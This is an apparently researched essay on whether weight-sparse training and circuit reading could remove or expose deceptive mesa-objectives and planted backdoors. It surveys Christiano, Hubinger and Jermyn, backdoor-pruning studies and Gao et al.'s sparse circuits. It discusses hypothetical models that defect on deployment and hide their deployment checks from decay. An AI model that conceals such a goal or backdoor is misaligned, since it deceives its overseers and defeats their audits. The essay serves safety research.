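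Shah agreed that a table wouldn't work for unlimited inputs, but noted that real systems only face a finite number. He still expected the best solution to consist of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly, perhaps after identifying the kind of task. In his view, people learn when they don't know enough to write the heuristics down.

Hubinger has the stronger argument about lookup tables, at least when circuits are judged by size. Unused entries take up gates in a boolean circuit, just as unused weights count toward a limit on nonzero weights. Shah's point about heuristics is harder to answer, because it depends on how much the tasks have in common and how unpredictable they are. Nobody in the exchange showed whether a circuit built from heuristics would be larger or smaller than one that learns.

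Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no facts about deception, so the same steps work for any other property of a policy. The proof doesn't use the assumption about search either. It needs only a set of tasks whose smallest circuit has the property on at least one of them. The converse is trivial because a single task is a set of one. The commenter concluded that the questions about sets of tasks and single tasks are equivalent.

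Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, and said the story about search was meant to make the assumptions plausible. So the mathematics adds little to the case for deception. If the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks would never deceive on any of them, the reduction can't produce a deceptive circuit. The reduction does show that a defender of the conjecture can't treat single tasks as safe while conceding that sets of tasks might not be.

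### Whether the search for small circuits is to blame

A later commenter on Christiano's question finds Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but asks whether the search for small circuits is itself responsible for the deception. In Hubinger's construction, the outer search selects for small size and finds a circuit that runs a different kind of search. This inner search produces the deceptive policy, so the outer search might be an "innocent bystander".

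If so, the approach may be repairable. The comment describes a hypothetical model that makes long-term forecasts, which people can't check directly. To make a forecast, the model searches for a predictor that does well on some practice data, then uses that predictor. It could run an ordinary search, or one that heavily penalises computation and is known to be safe. When the two searches led to different forecasts, evaluators who understand why the penalty helps would put more trust in the forecast from the safe search. Their ratings would then train the model to use that search internally.

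This works only if the safe search performs about as well as the alternatives and the evaluators can tell which search the model used. According to the comment, it is totally unclear whether the approach could be applied recursively in this way, but the idea is worth pursuing.

Direct attempts to establish the guarantee have made little progress. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a toy model that runs a growing list of programs side by side, giving each a few steps at a time. Changing how quickly new programs join the list changes whether the search favours short programs or fast ones. The model's behaviour was too discontinuous to yield much insight. Another attempt restricted circuits to trees, in which no intermediate result feeds more than one later gate, but trees seemed too limited to solve interesting problems.

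### How a trained sparse network differs from the smallest circuit

The conjecture concerns the smallest circuit for a given level of performance, whereas Gao and colleagues fix the number of nonzero weights and train for the lowest loss. In principle, these can lead to the same network. If training found the best possible network with 10 million nonzero weights, and no smaller network had an equally low loss, that network would be the smallest one for its level of performance. A network that used any of its weights for an unnecessary check would have a higher loss, because it could have used those weights to predict better.

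A network at that minimum could not contain a weight that never affects performance on the training inputs, because setting that weight to zero would leave an equally good network with one fewer nonzero weight. But the network could still have weights that are useful in training and harmful elsewhere. For example, if every signed invoice in the training data were within the limit, the smallest rule would approve any signed invoice, whatever the amount. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists this tendency to take shortcuts among the reasons to be pessimistic about penalising computation.

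Training may not find the smallest circuit for a task. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of neurons is NP-hard for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even with one input and one output. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently, and most researchers doubt that one exists. But the theorem is about the number of neurons, not weights, and it concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that training usually ends far from the minimum.

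Removing parts from a circuit until no more can go doesn't guarantee finding the smallest one either. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a subset-minimal circuit, which breaks if any part is removed, from a cardinally minimal one, which has the fewest parts possible. Suppose a network has to output an invoice's total, given the net price, the tax and the total. It could add the first two, using two weights, or copy the third, using one. The first solution breaks if either weight is removed, but it is twice the size of the second.

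A contest to build tiny transformers gives some idea of how large the gap can be. Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Codex produced one with 1,644 parameters and Claude Code one with 6,080. A later entrant trained a 57-parameter model that added perfectly. At first only about 10% of random starting points led to a working model, but changing the mix of training examples raised this to 100%. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI agent for research, reports a five-parameter transformer that the agent designed instead of training. It answered all 10,010 test additions correctly.

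These models have different architectures, and the five-parameter one has useful built-in structure that isn't counted in its total, such as a position signal that repeats every 11 tokens. Part of the gap between five and 57 therefore comes from what counts as a parameter. The first two trained models are still about 29 and 107 times the size of the 57-parameter one, and the task is far simpler than writing Python.

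Transformers also differ from boolean circuits in that they apply the same weights at every token position, whereas a boolean circuit uses each gate once per input. A model with 10 million nonzero weights might perform roughly 10 billion multiplications on a 1,000-token text, and more if it then writes a long answer. Limiting the number of nonzero weights limits both the computation at each position and the length of the program's description, so it favours short programs as well as fast ones. Hubinger's argument for expecting deception depends on the preference for short programs. Christiano thought his question had little direct importance because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, and he gave weight sharing as an example.

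Removing deceptive reasoning may save little. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger points out that a deceptive model with memory could store its idea of the intended objective and look it up, instead of working it out each time. The speed penalty would then apply only to the lookup. The stored objective would still take up weights, though the model may need most of those anyway.

A proof of Christiano's conjecture would not rule out deception in a real sparse model, because the conjecture covers only circuits of exactly the minimum size. If the minimum for some task were 10 million weights, a network 1% larger would have 100,000 extra weights, 2,000 times Carlsmith's rough figure of fifty for a pointer.

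Hubinger's reduction is a worst-case argument. It requires tasks varied enough to make internal learning worthwhile, at least one of which leads that learning to a deceptive policy, so it doesn't show that a real sparse model is likely to be deceptive. Small models trained only on Python may never meet those conditions. A more general sparse model would be more likely to meet them, but whether it kept a concealed goal would depend on which weights were removed during training.

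## Working out what sparse training removes and what it keeps

In sparse training, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each matrix, regardless of what each weight does. Whether a weight survives therefore depends on what makes it grow or shrink. One influence is its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. The other is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step.

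### How unused weights disappear

Leaving out refinements such as momentum, each training step changes a weight $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\hat g + \lambda w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, $\hat g$ is the gradient after the optimiser has rescaled it, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, which Gao and colleagues set to 0.1. For a weight joining one unit to another, the gradient on a given input is the first unit's activation multiplied by the effect of the second unit's total on the loss. If either of these is zero on every training input, the weight has no gradient and can only decay. After $t$ steps at a constant learning rate, its size is

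$$w_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\, w_0.$$

In the invoice example, $k$ was always 0 in training, so its weight of 2 had no gradient. At a learning rate of 0.01, that weight would shrink by 0.1% per step. After about 1,400 steps it would fall below 0.5, and the account could no longer get an unsigned invoice approved. After about 5,300 steps it would be down to 0.01. The weights on $s$ and $o$ would not shrink like this, because shrinking them raises the loss and the gradient pushes them back.

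An optimiser setting that Gao and colleagues chose also works against rarely used weights. AdamW normally divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight with tiny gradients changes almost as fast as one with large gradients. Gao and colleagues add 0.1 to the divisor instead of the usual value of about 0.00000001. Tiny gradients then produce tiny updates, which weight decay easily outweighs.

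Decay shrinks weights but never brings them to exactly zero by itself. The training procedure sets the smallest weights to zero as it reduces the number allowed to be nonzero. In the sparsest models, a weight survives only if it is among roughly the largest thousandth of its matrix, and one that has been decaying since the start is unlikely to be.

Removal slows once the budget of nonzero weights reaches its final size. A deleted weight can return only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight; otherwise the next cut sets it back to zero. A dormant weight can therefore survive until it has shrunk to about the size of one update. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method doesn't explore different sets of nonzero weights as efficiently as it could. The learning rate also falls towards the end of training, which weakens both decay and the updates that could displace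 a dormant weight, so a weight that goes dormant late may survive training.

Training also seems unlikely to build elaborate machinery that is dormant from the start. Gradients strengthen a weight only when that helps on some training input, so machinery that no input ever activated would have to arise by chance. Dormant machinery is more likely to be left over from when it was active, as with a backdoor whose trigger no longer appears in the data. Sparse training should remove much of it if training continues for long enough after the machinery goes dormant.

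### Why a useful goal survives

The goal of a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer helps it do well in training, so the weights behind that goal get gradients. If weight decay shrinks one of them, the loss rises and the gradient restores it, just as it would restore a weight that helps match brackets in Python code.

A smaller circuit without the objective may exist, as Christiano conjectured, and the budget creates some pressure towards it. But training changes a network gradually. Removing one part of the goal's circuit makes the predictions worse unless a replacement already performs the same function, and nothing guarantees that a replacement will develop alongside the original.

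Whether sparse training removes the part that decides when to defect depends on how the network implements it. If a unit is silent throughout training and switches on only when it is time to defect, the weights leading out of it have no gradient, so they decay. A network could instead use a unit that is on throughout training and switches off when it is time to defect. If the rest of the network relies on that unit's steady signal, its weights survive because deleting it would raise the loss. A bias, a constant added to a unit's total, could supply the same signal with a single parameter. The budget favours that smaller solution, but training still has to find it.

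### Quotas and prices

A limit on the number of nonzero weights is a quota. Developers could instead charge a price $c$ for each nonzero weight and train the network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(W) + c\,\lVert W \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. At the minimum, a weight remains only if removing it would raise the loss by at least $c$, so there are no useless weights. Under a quota, a useless weight has to go only if a useful one could take its place. When there are more useful candidates than places, a quota works much like a price. When there are spare places, keeping a useless weight costs nothing.

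Gao and colleagues set a separate quota for each matrix, which makes spare places more likely. Suppose two matrices may each keep 10 of their 1,000 weights, and the first has 15 useful weights while the second has four. The first loses five useful weights, and the second fills its six spare places with its largest remaining weights, even though they are useless. A penalty on each nonzero weight, if small enough to keep all 19 useful weights, would still remove the useless ones.

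The minimum of four nonzero values per neuron or attention channel has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues say it may artificially keep irrelevant neurons alive. They found that it made the loss worse, and they are unsure whether they would use it again. They also report that training leaves many dead neurons. If 1,000 dead neurons had four nonzero weights each, 4,000 weights would do nothing in training.

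Such leftovers are unlikely to form a working plan, and their effect is limited. Gao and colleagues found that reducing the number of nonzero weights harms capability, which suggests that useful weights outnumber places across the network and that any spare places are confined to particular matrices and neurons. Weight decay also keeps shrinking a weight in a spare place. In the invoice example, the weight on $k$ could keep its place at a size of 0.01, but it would be far too small to change a decision. Without weight decay, the quota would leave the rule fully working.

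### Why dormant units cost little under activation sparsity

Activation sparsity does much less to remove circuits that are rarely or never active in training. A common method of encouraging it adds a penalty for each unit equal to the average size of its activation over the training inputs. A unit with an activation of 1 on every input adds 1 to the penalty, while a unit that reaches 1 on one input in a million and is 0 on the rest adds only 0.000001. A unit that never fires in training adds nothing.

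Gao and colleagues cap the number of active units instead of using a penalty. In a layer of 2,000 units, the cap allows 500 to be active at once. A dormant mechanism with 100 units does not count toward the cap until its trigger appears. All 100 units must then have activations strong enough to rank among the largest 500.

Each nonzero weight counts toward the limit on nonzero weights, whether or not the current input uses it. A weight that lowers the loss by 1 on one input in a million lowers the average loss by only 0.000001, but it counts as much toward the limit as a weight that helps on every input. Weight sparsity therefore works against all rare behaviour, whether it is a backdoor or the recall of an obscure but useful fact. An activation penalty does not put rare behaviour at this disadvantage, because when a unit fires less often, its penalty shrinks along with its benefit.

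### Penalising parts that training rarely exercises

In *Training Trace Priors* (2022), the AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn proposed another approach, which is to penalise dormant machinery directly. A prior here is a preference for some circuits over others, in addition to the preference for low loss. Jermyn reasoned that a deceptive model needs machinery that specifies when and how to defect. If that machinery is never active in training, training has never tested it and nobody has grounds to trust it.

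His proposal applies to boolean circuits and uses a record of every gate's output on the training inputs. A gate's score is the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1, raised to a high power, plus the fraction on which it outputs 0, raised to the same power. The prior favours circuits whose gates have a low total score. With a power of 20, a gate whose output never changes scores 1, one that gives the same output 90% of the time scores about 0.12, and one that outputs 1 half the time scores almost 0.

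Jermyn first considered a measure based on entropy, which favours gates that are on half the time. This would discourage a network that sees many more cats than dogs from keeping a separate circuit for recognising dogs. The high power allows such a circuit as long as dogs appear often enough to activate it. Both versions penalise a gate that is always on as heavily as one that is always off, so they would penalise either kind of defection unit.

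One commenter objected that the idea doesn't transfer easily to neural networks. A randomly initialised network violates the entropy version of the preference from the start, and it would have to learn to satisfy the penalty before it could learn the task. Honest and deceptive networks would both have to do this, so the penalty might no longer favour honest ones by the time deception was possible. Jermyn agreed that a prior that works well for boolean circuits can work badly as a training penalty.

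Jermyn thought a different problem was more serious. A model might check whether it is in training or deployed for real use, and do so in a different part of the network on each input. Every gate involved would then also do ordinary work, so none would stand out as inactive. He estimated that this would add only a little complexity.

Another commenter suggested using weight decay. If a set of weights doesn't affect the loss, no gradient stops decay from pushing them towards zero. Sparse training works in roughly the same way, but adds a hard limit. Jermyn replied that a moving check would escape weight decay too, because every weight would be useful on some inputs. The commenter doubted that training would produce this, because choosing a location for the check would itself take weights, which would also decay. The commenter also found it unclear what would push training to build many copies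 of a check and vary their use.

Jermyn answered with an example that needs no such push. A network might learn to work as an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions, in this case written in the network's own language. Each of the network's repeated blocks would carry out one instruction. If the instructions include a loop that runs longer on some inputs, everything after the loop, including the deployment check, shifts to later blocks on those inputs. The check moves as a side effect, and the blocks that carry it out survive because ordinary tasks need them.

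So decay might not remove the machinery that runs the check, but the network also has to store the program. If the program contains separate instructions for deployment, and training never reaches them, the weights that store only those instructions get no gradient and should still decay. A model with an active goal wouldn't need such instructions, because it could work out what to do in deployment using the same planning it uses for ordinary tasks.

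Another comment on the post gives an arithmetic example. A model trained only on sums of two single digits, with the smaller one first, might correctly answer 10 + 2 by applying the algorithm it used in training to a new kind of input. Deception might likewise come from mechanisms that the model used in training and later applies to new inputs. Removing everything that training never used would not prevent that.

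### Pruning networks with planted backdoors

Backdoors provide the most direct experimental evidence about removing conditional behaviour. A backdoor is usually much simpler than a goal, since it links a trigger to a response without planning. The results depend partly on whether the trigger appears in the data that guides the pruning.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes early experiments on three networks. One recognised faces but identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. Another recognised spoken digits but gave wrong answers when the audio contained a certain noise, and the third misclassified traffic signs that had a sticky note on them. The researchers ran each network on clean inputs, which had none of these triggers, and measured how active the neurons in its last convolutional layer were. They then removed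 neurons from that layer, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about 4%.

Pruning one layer's neurons, starting with those least active on clean inputs, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The neurons behind the backdoors were mostly silent on clean inputs, so pruning removed them before the neurons needed for normal performance. But the backdoors kept working well until between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed.

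Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on clean data without any pruning. This eliminated the face backdoor, but the speech backdoor still worked 43.5% of the time and the traffic-sign backdoor 92.1% of the time. They attribute these failures to the fact that clean inputs don't activate the backdoor neurons, so those neurons get little or no gradient and their weights barely change. Pruning followed by fine-tuning worked better, reducing the success rates to 0% for the face backdoor, 2% for speech and 28.8% for traffic signs.

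They also showed that a backdoor can share its neurons with normal behaviour, which makes pruning alone much less useful. In the face network, pruning reduced accuracy on clean inputs to below 23% before it weakened the backdoor. Fine-tuning is more effective against a shared backdoor because clean inputs activate the shared neurons, producing gradients that update their weights.

In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on datasets in which 1% of the images contained a small patch meant to make the network choose a particular class. They repeatedly trained each network and removed the smallest 20% of its remaining weights, keeping the patched images in the data throughout. Recognising the patch lowered the training loss in every round, so the backdoor should survive if the argument about gradients is right.

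At sparsities below 90%, the networks kept both their accuracy on clean images and the backdoor. Above 99%, accuracy on clean images could collapse before the backdoor did. In one network, the trigger still worked on 94.49% of images while accuracy on clean images was 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

Those two figures would look much the same if the network had broken down and was assigning almost every image to the target class. Chen and colleagues found better evidence that it still detected the patch when they used very sparse networks to reconstruct triggers from random noise images. For one type of trigger, the reconstructed patch worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 48% for a patch reconstructed from the dense network. This makes extreme pruning useful for detecting backdoors. The result below 90% sparsity matters more for judging sparse models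 that people might use, because those networks still worked normally.

Later experiments on language models are less consistent. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of removing attention heads without knowing the backdoor's trigger. Selecting heads by their gradients worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, while methods based on reinforcement learning and on Bayesian uncertainty worked better against triggers based on writing style.

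In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested five pruning methods on backdoored language models. They expected backdoors to be more localised than general ability, and therefore easier to remove. One backdoor made models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Before pruning, it worked about 21% of the time on average. Removing half the attention heads reduced this to about 10%, and removing half the MLP layers reduced it to about 7%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to between 43% and 45%, about three-quarters of its original level.

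Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor degrades faster than general ability. The difference shrinks after correcting for guessing, which gives 25% on MMLU. Above that level, the pruned models kept roughly 55% to 60% of their original score. Removing attention heads left about 48% of the backdoor's success, and removing MLP layers left a third. A damaged model may also be worse at producing a harmful answer for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

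A second backdoor, which made answers strongly negative in tone, was harder to remove. Pruning half of the heads or layers cut its success rate from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to about 44%. At 90% sparsity, MMLU accuracy was no better than guessing, but the backdoor's measured success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. The rise may partly reflect how the judge model scored incoherent text. The rate of strongly negative answers without the trigger, at the same sparsity, would help show whether the backdoor had become stronger or the models had become more negative in general.

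Pruning works much better when it targets the neurons tied to the backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) observed that a trigger makes a model process a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. Their method searches for tokens that have this effect, then removes the neurons most closely tied to it. Across six open models, removing 0.1% of the neurons cut the backdoors' success rates by more than 95% in relative terms, while the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

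That is a far better trade-off than Hughes and colleagues got by removing half of a model's heads or layers. But Li and colleagues were looking for a known behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, and used examples of such requests to find the neurons. Sparse training selects weights only by their size, without comparable information about an unknown goal.

### The missing experiment

All of these experiments pruned networks that started out dense. No published study appears to have planted an objective in a model trained to be weight-sparse from the start. Gao and colleagues examined 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing the right closing bracket. The replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* used short stories and tasks such as matching a pronoun to a name. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests explanations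 of single weights in weight-sparse models from both projects.

Part of the missing test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could add a harmless backdoor to the Python data, such as an unusual comment that makes the model write a particular function name. They could leave the trigger in the data throughout training, withdraw it before the nonzero budget starts to shrink, or withdraw it after the budget reaches its final size. If the argument about gradients is right, the backdoor should survive in the first case, mostly disappear in the second, and fade more slowly in the third, where some of it might remain if the trigger was withdrawn late. Comparing these models with dense models trained with the same weight decay would show how much sparsity contributed to the backdoor's disappearance.

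Testing an active goal would be harder because the model would need to pursue an unintended objective that also helped it do well on ordinary training inputs. Small models trained on Python may be too limited for that. If researchers built such a model, then by the same argument, sparse training should usually leave the goal in place.

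## Reading the circuits of a sparse model

If sparse training leaves a useful goal in place, an auditor has to look for it among the remaining weights. Even a very sparse model can have millions of them, too many to read one by one. Gao and colleagues therefore start with a single behaviour and isolate the part of the network that produces it.

### Extracting a circuit for one task

They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, the code contains an unfinished string, and the model has to close it with whichever quotation mark opened it, single or double. In another, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list.

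The nodes of these circuits are as small as the architecture allows. Each node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each edge is one nonzero weight. Even a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, the researchers give every node an adjustable number that acts as a switch. When the number is above zero, the node works normally. Otherwise, they replace its activation with its average over the training data, at every token position. They train only the switches, to minimise

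$$\text{task loss} + c\,k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes still switched on and $c$ is a price per node. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in its number usually changes nothing. The researchers get around this by using the gradient of a smooth curve that resembles the switch. The results depend heavily on settings such as $c$, so they run the search 256 times for each model and task, adjusting the settings as they go.

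Finally, they adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing between two answers gives a loss of about 0.69. The pruned model is often over- or underconfident, so they also rescale its outputs, though they are unsure whether this is justified in general.

The 16-fold difference in average circuit size between sparse and dense models held at every task-loss target the researchers set. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance fell sharply when the researchers switched off only the circuit. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the separate question of whether such a small circuit matches what the full model does.

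Reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the network while keeping that number fixed made circuits smaller and the model more capable, since each neuron then had fewer connections. Training for longer generally made the model better at predicting code but its circuits larger.

### Closing a string with nine edges

The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing tasks whose circuits looked simple. The one that closes strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. In code such as `print("hello")`, the model's vocabulary treats the opening bracket and the quotation mark after it as one token, and the circuit works as follows:

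1. The opening token puts a signal in the residual stream. As OpenAI describes it, one channel stands for single quotation marks and another for double ones.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One gives a positive output for either kind of mark, so it detects quotations. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening token and copies the type to the current position. An attention head compares a "query" at the current token with a "key" at each earlier token, then copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. Here the key comes from the neuron that detects quotations and the value from the neuron that records the type.
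4. A positive value makes the model predict a double quotation mark, and a negative value a single one.

The query in the third step appeared to be the same whatever the text. To check, the researchers fixed it at a constant value across all the training data. This raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did, so treating it as constant is a reasonable simplification.

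The four main components are the two neurons, a channel shared by the query and key, and a channel for the value. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections to follow, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without any examples of the task.

An auditor looking for a concealed goal couldn't use the pruning method, because it needs examples of a known behaviour and the auditor doesn't know what the goal would make the model do, or on which inputs. The auditor could instead follow connections from one component to the next, or explain weights one at a time, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* does. Following connections is practical only if each component has few of them and a fairly consistent role. Only some nodes in the string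 circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data.

### Nested lists and variable types

The circuit for closing lists is harder to trace. Each opening bracket writes a signal to three residual channels. An attention head in an early layer attends almost equally to every token, so it averages that signal over the text so far. A second head uses the average as its query and turns it into a yes-or-no signal. If the query is strong enough, the head's attention moves off a fixed default, called an attention sink, and its output signals that the list needs two closing brackets.

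Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Over the first 10 tokens, the signal averages 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.2 for a nested list with two. A threshold between those values separates the two lists.

This account uses only six channels, but they have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges, because these seemed redundant. For example, a head in the next layer mostly amplified the averaged bracket signal. Replacing its contribution with a rescaled copy of the earlier head's output raised the model's loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for removing the contribution entirely, so the head was mostly but not completely redundant. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used carelessly.

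The third circuit tracks a variable's type. The code first sets a variable named `current` to either an empty set or an empty string. Later the model must choose between `.add`, which suits a set, and `+=`, which suits a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type to the current position. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

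The researchers are confident about how the model closes strings and "reasonably confident" about the list circuit. They say only that they believe their account of the circuit for variable types. They think the list circuit would probably be difficult to trace without examples of the task, and that the same may be true of the variable-type circuit. All three tasks are far simpler than deciding when to deceive an overseer.

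### Predicting errors from the list circuit

Understanding the list circuit did reveal an error that ordinary examples of the task had not. Because the circuit averages over all the earlier text, an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the list look nested. In the example above, the comment would result in two brackets in 10 tokens, an average of 0.2. When Gao and colleagues added such a comment, the model closed a flat list with two brackets.

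A very long nested list should cause the opposite error. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, lower than for the short flat list. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and its errors closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

This is good evidence that the researchers understood an important part of the mechanism, since an incorrect account would be unlikely to predict such specific errors. It also suggests how reading a circuit could help an auditor predict what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. However, both errors come from machinery that the model uses on ordinary lists. The researchers could find that machinery because they already had a task that activated it, and an auditor looking for a dormant behaviour may not have such a task.

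### The cost of reading

Each of the three circuits took about a researcher-day to analyse, which included removing unneeded nodes that the pruning had missed and testing what the remaining ones did. More complex behaviours would probably take longer. In circuits for harder tasks, a single concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things. Some nodes also carry information in how active they are, so knowing when they are active isn't enough to explain them. For example, one node in the list circuit distinguishes between being outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one.

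Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones, partly because their nonzero weights are scattered and graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues note that an Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on the hardware built for such blocks, and about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip.

The researchers expect complex behaviour in more capable models to involve extremely large circuits, even if circuits can be kept readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. People may need automated tools to understand circuits that large. The researchers also think capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

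### Bridges to dense models

Most models that an auditor would want to examine are dense, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model to imitate an existing dense one. At each attention or MLP block, "bridges" convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together to predict code, to translate activations accurately, and to match the dense model's final prediction in mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

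The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that recorded whether a single or double quotation mark had opened a string, as in the circuit described above. They gave the dense model a string opened with a double mark, changed that channel to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

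In a second test, the dense model should have started a new line after `return True`. The researchers changed a channel that helps identify lines ending in a colon, such as `while True:`. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

Understanding a frontier model on all its training data in this way would take too many resources, so Gao and colleagues proposed using narrow sets of examples, such as those involving deception. A narrow set might help with a goal that affects the model's ordinary decisions, because researchers could collect inputs on which the goal is active. It is less likely to help with behaviour that appears only under unknown conditions. The sparse model learns to match the dense one on the chosen inputs, and nothing in its training makes it copy mechanisms that those inputs never activate.

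### Splitting dense weights into sparse parts

A newer method starts from the dense model's weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB.$$

This inserts intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs through one column of $A$ and writes to a few outputs through one row of $B$. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, which has a million weights, what the researchers call 50% sparsity means that $A$ and $B$ together have 500,000 nonzero entries. An auditor can then rank the units by their effect on a task and keep the most important ones, much as in a sparse model.

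Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small. Their method needed a few thousand tokens of text to approach the original model's performance, whereas methods that train a replacement needed about a million. The circuits from their method also had fewer edges at the same task performance. They found similar advantages when they replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model.

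They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The small errors in each matrix added up, giving a loss of 3.90 on new text. Training the nonzero entries further, without adding any, reduced this to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same 26.77 million nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45 and needed about 140 times as much text.

On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were similar in size. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits did little or no harm to performance, so the model didn't depend on them. But this comparison is weak evidence about the sparsest models by Gao and colleagues, because only about 68% of the weights in this sparse-trained model were zero, compared with 99.9% in theirs, and it had no activation sparsity.

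An auditor would also have to consider what the approximation leaves out. The standard version chooses $A$ and $B$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the input to the matrix on sample text. If one entry of $h$ is always zero in the sample, the weights that read it can disappear at no cost. In the invoice example, that would remove the rule favouring one account from the copy under inspection while leaving it in the original model.

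Yan and colleagues also tested a version that uses no sample text and minimises $\lVert W - AB \rVert^2$ instead, so dropping a large weight increases the error even if no sample input uses that weight. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, this version's error in reproducing the weights was 37%, compared with 41.5% for the standard version. The standard version predicted text better at high sparsity. The version without sample text seems safer for finding dormant behaviour, but the researchers didn't test either version on a model with a planted backdoor.

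Another problem is that the full replacement is trained further to predict text, with no requirement to match the original model's computation, so an auditor could read a mechanism that the original does not have. Yan and colleagues warn that their circuits are not unique and may miss rare cases that matter for safety. They recommend using the method alongside behavioural tests, not to certify that a model is safe.

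### What activation sparsity makes readable

Activation sparsity can make individual units easier to understand without making the connections between them sparse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

With this function, inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. The researchers then spent a minute or two examining each of several hundred neurons, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

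In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers later became more pessimistic about this test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active but several other meanings when it is weakly active.

On its own, the new function made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding the normalisation step, which can scale suppressed features back up, restored the lost performance. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. Elhage and colleagues worried that people who looked only at the clear, strong activations could wrongly believe they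 understood all the features.

Sparse autoencoders are now a more common way to study dense models. An autoencoder of this kind is a separate network that approximates a model's activations $x$ as a combination of learned directions:

$$x \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m.$$

Each direction $d_j$ should represent one feature, $b$ is a constant, and only a few of the strengths $z_j$ are nonzero on any one input. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by its variance explained, which is the share of the variation in $x$ that it reproduces.

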